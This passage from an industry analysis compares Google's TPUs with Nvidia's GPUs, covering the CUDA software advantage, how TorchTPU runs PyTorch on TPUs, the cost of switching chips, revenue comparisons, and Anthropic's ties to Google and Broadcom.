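Vahdat doesn't say whom he includes in his count of nearly 100 TPU customers. The count presumably leaves out many small cloud users, since Google has rented out TPUs for years. The count also doesn't show how much TPU demand depends on Anthropic. If Anthropic cut back, dozens of trading firms and universities couldn't make up for it.

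### What CUDA does for Nvidia

A customer who switches to TPUs has to replace software as well as chips. Nvidia introduced CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, in 2007, and has since added many tuned libraries and tools.

Most AI developers never use CUDA directly. They write in PyTorch, an open-source library. When a PyTorch program multiplies two matrices, it calls a kernel, a small program for one operation on one kind of chip. On an Nvidia GPU, that kernel usually comes from a CUDA library. Companies that need more speed write their own kernels, and those won't run on a TPU.

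Google built its software around JAX and the XLA compiler, and programmers write TPU kernels by hand in a language called Pallas. This works well inside Google, but most outside companies would have to rewrite their code and retrain their engineers to use TPUs.

Google has tried three ways of running PyTorch on TPUs, as SemiAnalysis recounts. The first, PyTorch/XLA, collected operations and compiled them later instead of running each one immediately. The second, TorchAX, intercepted every PyTorch operation and translated it into JAX, but the extra layers caused many problems. The third is TorchTPU, which makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device:

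1. The programmer moves the model and its data to a device called "tpu", where a program for Nvidia GPUs would use "cuda".
2. PyTorch passes each operation to TorchTPU.
3. During testing, the TPU can run the operations one at a time, so the programmer can check each result.
4. For full speed, PyTorch records the operations as a graph, and TorchTPU translates the graph into StableHLO, a standard format that XLA can read.
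5. XLA compiles it for the TPU.

PyTorch's usual tools for dividing a model among many chips work too. Developers of vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving language models, can therefore reuse much more of their existing code.

### What TorchTPU leaves unchanged

TorchTPU doesn't run CUDA code. XLA is still the compiler, and the kernels that matter most for speed are still specific to TPUs. A company with its own CUDA kernels has to find or write replacements in Pallas. It may also have to change the sizes and layout of its matrices to fill the TPU's large systolic arrays. SemiAnalysis expects most existing Pallas kernels to carry over from the older software, some with small changes.

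A new compiler could reduce this work. Helion, a language for writing kernels in the style of PyTorch, can now produce Pallas code, so a programmer could in principle write a kernel once for both GPUs and TPUs. The kernel would probably still need tuning on each chip.

In early September, TorchTPU was in private beta, and SemiAnalysis expected Google to release it as open source in mid-October. By mid-November, Google Cloud was calling it open source, so the release seems to have gone ahead. But Google Cloud's product page linked to the code for JAX and XLA and only to documentation for TorchTPU.

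Nvidia also has an advantage when a new open model comes out. In September, vLLM and SGLang focused on supporting Nvidia's GPUs on the day of a model's release, with passable support for AMD's, while TPU users often had to wait. SemiAnalysis thinks TPUs could soon get release-day support too.

How much these costs matter depends on the size of the customer. Tuning one model for Ironwood took hundreds of hours of engineering. Suppose a company spends 500 hours at $200 an hour, or $100,000, to move a model from Nvidia's B200 to Ironwood, and saves the $0.041 per million tokens that SemiAnalysis's comparison implies at 100 tokens a second. It breaks even after

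$100,000 ÷ $0.041 = 2.4 million million tokens, or 2.4 trillion

At Ironwood's measured speed, that takes about 15 days on 1,000 chips but more than four years on ten. The calculation leaves out the risk of delays and the cost of maintaining two sets of software. Even so, it explains why AI labs and trading firms are switching before ordinary companies do.

Anthropic has built software that assigns work to TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, which the company said in its filing took "years of significant investment". Anthropic can now choose among suppliers for each new order. Few companies could afford to build the same software, so TorchTPU matters most for the rest of the market.

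### How large is the threat to Nvidia?

Nvidia is still much larger than Google Cloud. It had revenue of about $216 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. Google Cloud had about $59 billion in 2025, and that includes storage, office software and everything else it sells. Nvidia also grew faster, by 65% compared with about 36%, although Google Cloud's growth reached 48% in the last quarter of 2025. Anthropic's minimum payments alone would add revenue each year equal to more than a quarter of Google Cloud's 2025 total.

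Broadcom's forecasts give a better idea of how sales of custom chips may grow. It expects AI chip revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, according to KSL. The 2028 figure is more than Nvidia's total revenue in the year to January 2026. But Broadcom also makes chips for Meta and OpenAI, and Nvidia will have grown by then too.

Shares of revenue understate how much computing runs on TPUs, because Google doesn't sell the ones it uses itself. The share of chip packaging capacity used for TPUs is a rough alternative. TrendForce estimates that Broadcom will take 22% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026, mainly for TPUs, which suggests that TPUs account for about a fifth of the most advanced AI packaging, or somewhat less. This measure doesn't account for how fast each chip is, so it isn't a share of computing power.

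TPUs can hurt Nvidia even when customers don't buy them. In the earlier comparison at 100 tokens a second, the B200 would have to cost about 18% less per hour to match Ironwood. A large customer that could credibly move its work to TPUs can ask Nvidia for that reduction. If the hardware made up, say, 70% of the hourly cost, Nvidia would have to cut its price by about 26%. Its high profit margins leave room for that, but the cut would be expensive if every large customer demanded one.

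For now, shortages protect Nvidia's sales. As long as Nvidia can sell every GPU it makes, a customer who chooses TPUs frees up GPUs for someone else. Anthropic's orders are consistent with this, since it has bought nearly every kind of AI chip it could get. Google and Nvidia compete more directly for chip packaging and memory than for customers.

Nvidia's GPUs are also available from all the large cloud companies, including Google. A company that builds its service on TPUs can't move it to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud without changing chips. At the conference where it introduced TPU 8t and TPU 8i, Google also announced that it would offer Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. It evidently expects many customers to keep asking for Nvidia hardware, and it earns money from them whichever chips they use.

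Many potential customers also compete with Google. Anthropic warns in its filing that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first and might learn things about its business that help them compete with it (Forlini quotes both warnings). Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude, so if TPUs ran short, Google would have to choose between its own products and its largest customer. Nvidia has less of a conflict because its main business is selling chips to AI companies.

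Owning TPUs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the owner still needs Google for software and the next generation of chips. The owner also becomes dependent on Broadcom. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom has potential conflicts of interest because it is both Anthropic's supplier and its lender. If Anthropic defaulted on certain payments, a large part of its lease payments could become due immediately, just when it might no longer be able to use Broadcom's loan.

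Google is also an investor in Anthropic. Rijo reports that it can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and it had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the public offering price. Anthropic's orders are therefore weaker evidence of the TPU's appeal than orders from a customer with no such ties. The same is true of some of Nvidia's sales. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research whom KSL quotes, says that Nvidia is committing "a massive amount of its balance sheet" and that Broadcom has to follow.

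Nvidia responded on X in November 2025, after The Information reported that Meta was considering TPUs for its own data centers. It said it was "delighted by Google's success" and called itself "a generation ahead of the industry" and "the only platform that runs every AI model".

Nvidia's claim to be a generation ahead is now weaker on cost, because Ironwood has since matched or beaten Blackwell in several of SemiAnalysis's tests. The claim is easier to defend on single-chip speed, where Rubin's specifications are far ahead of TPU 8's. Nvidia's claim to run every model matters more to ordinary customers, who want to download a new model and have it work the same day. Google can't yet promise them that on a TPU.
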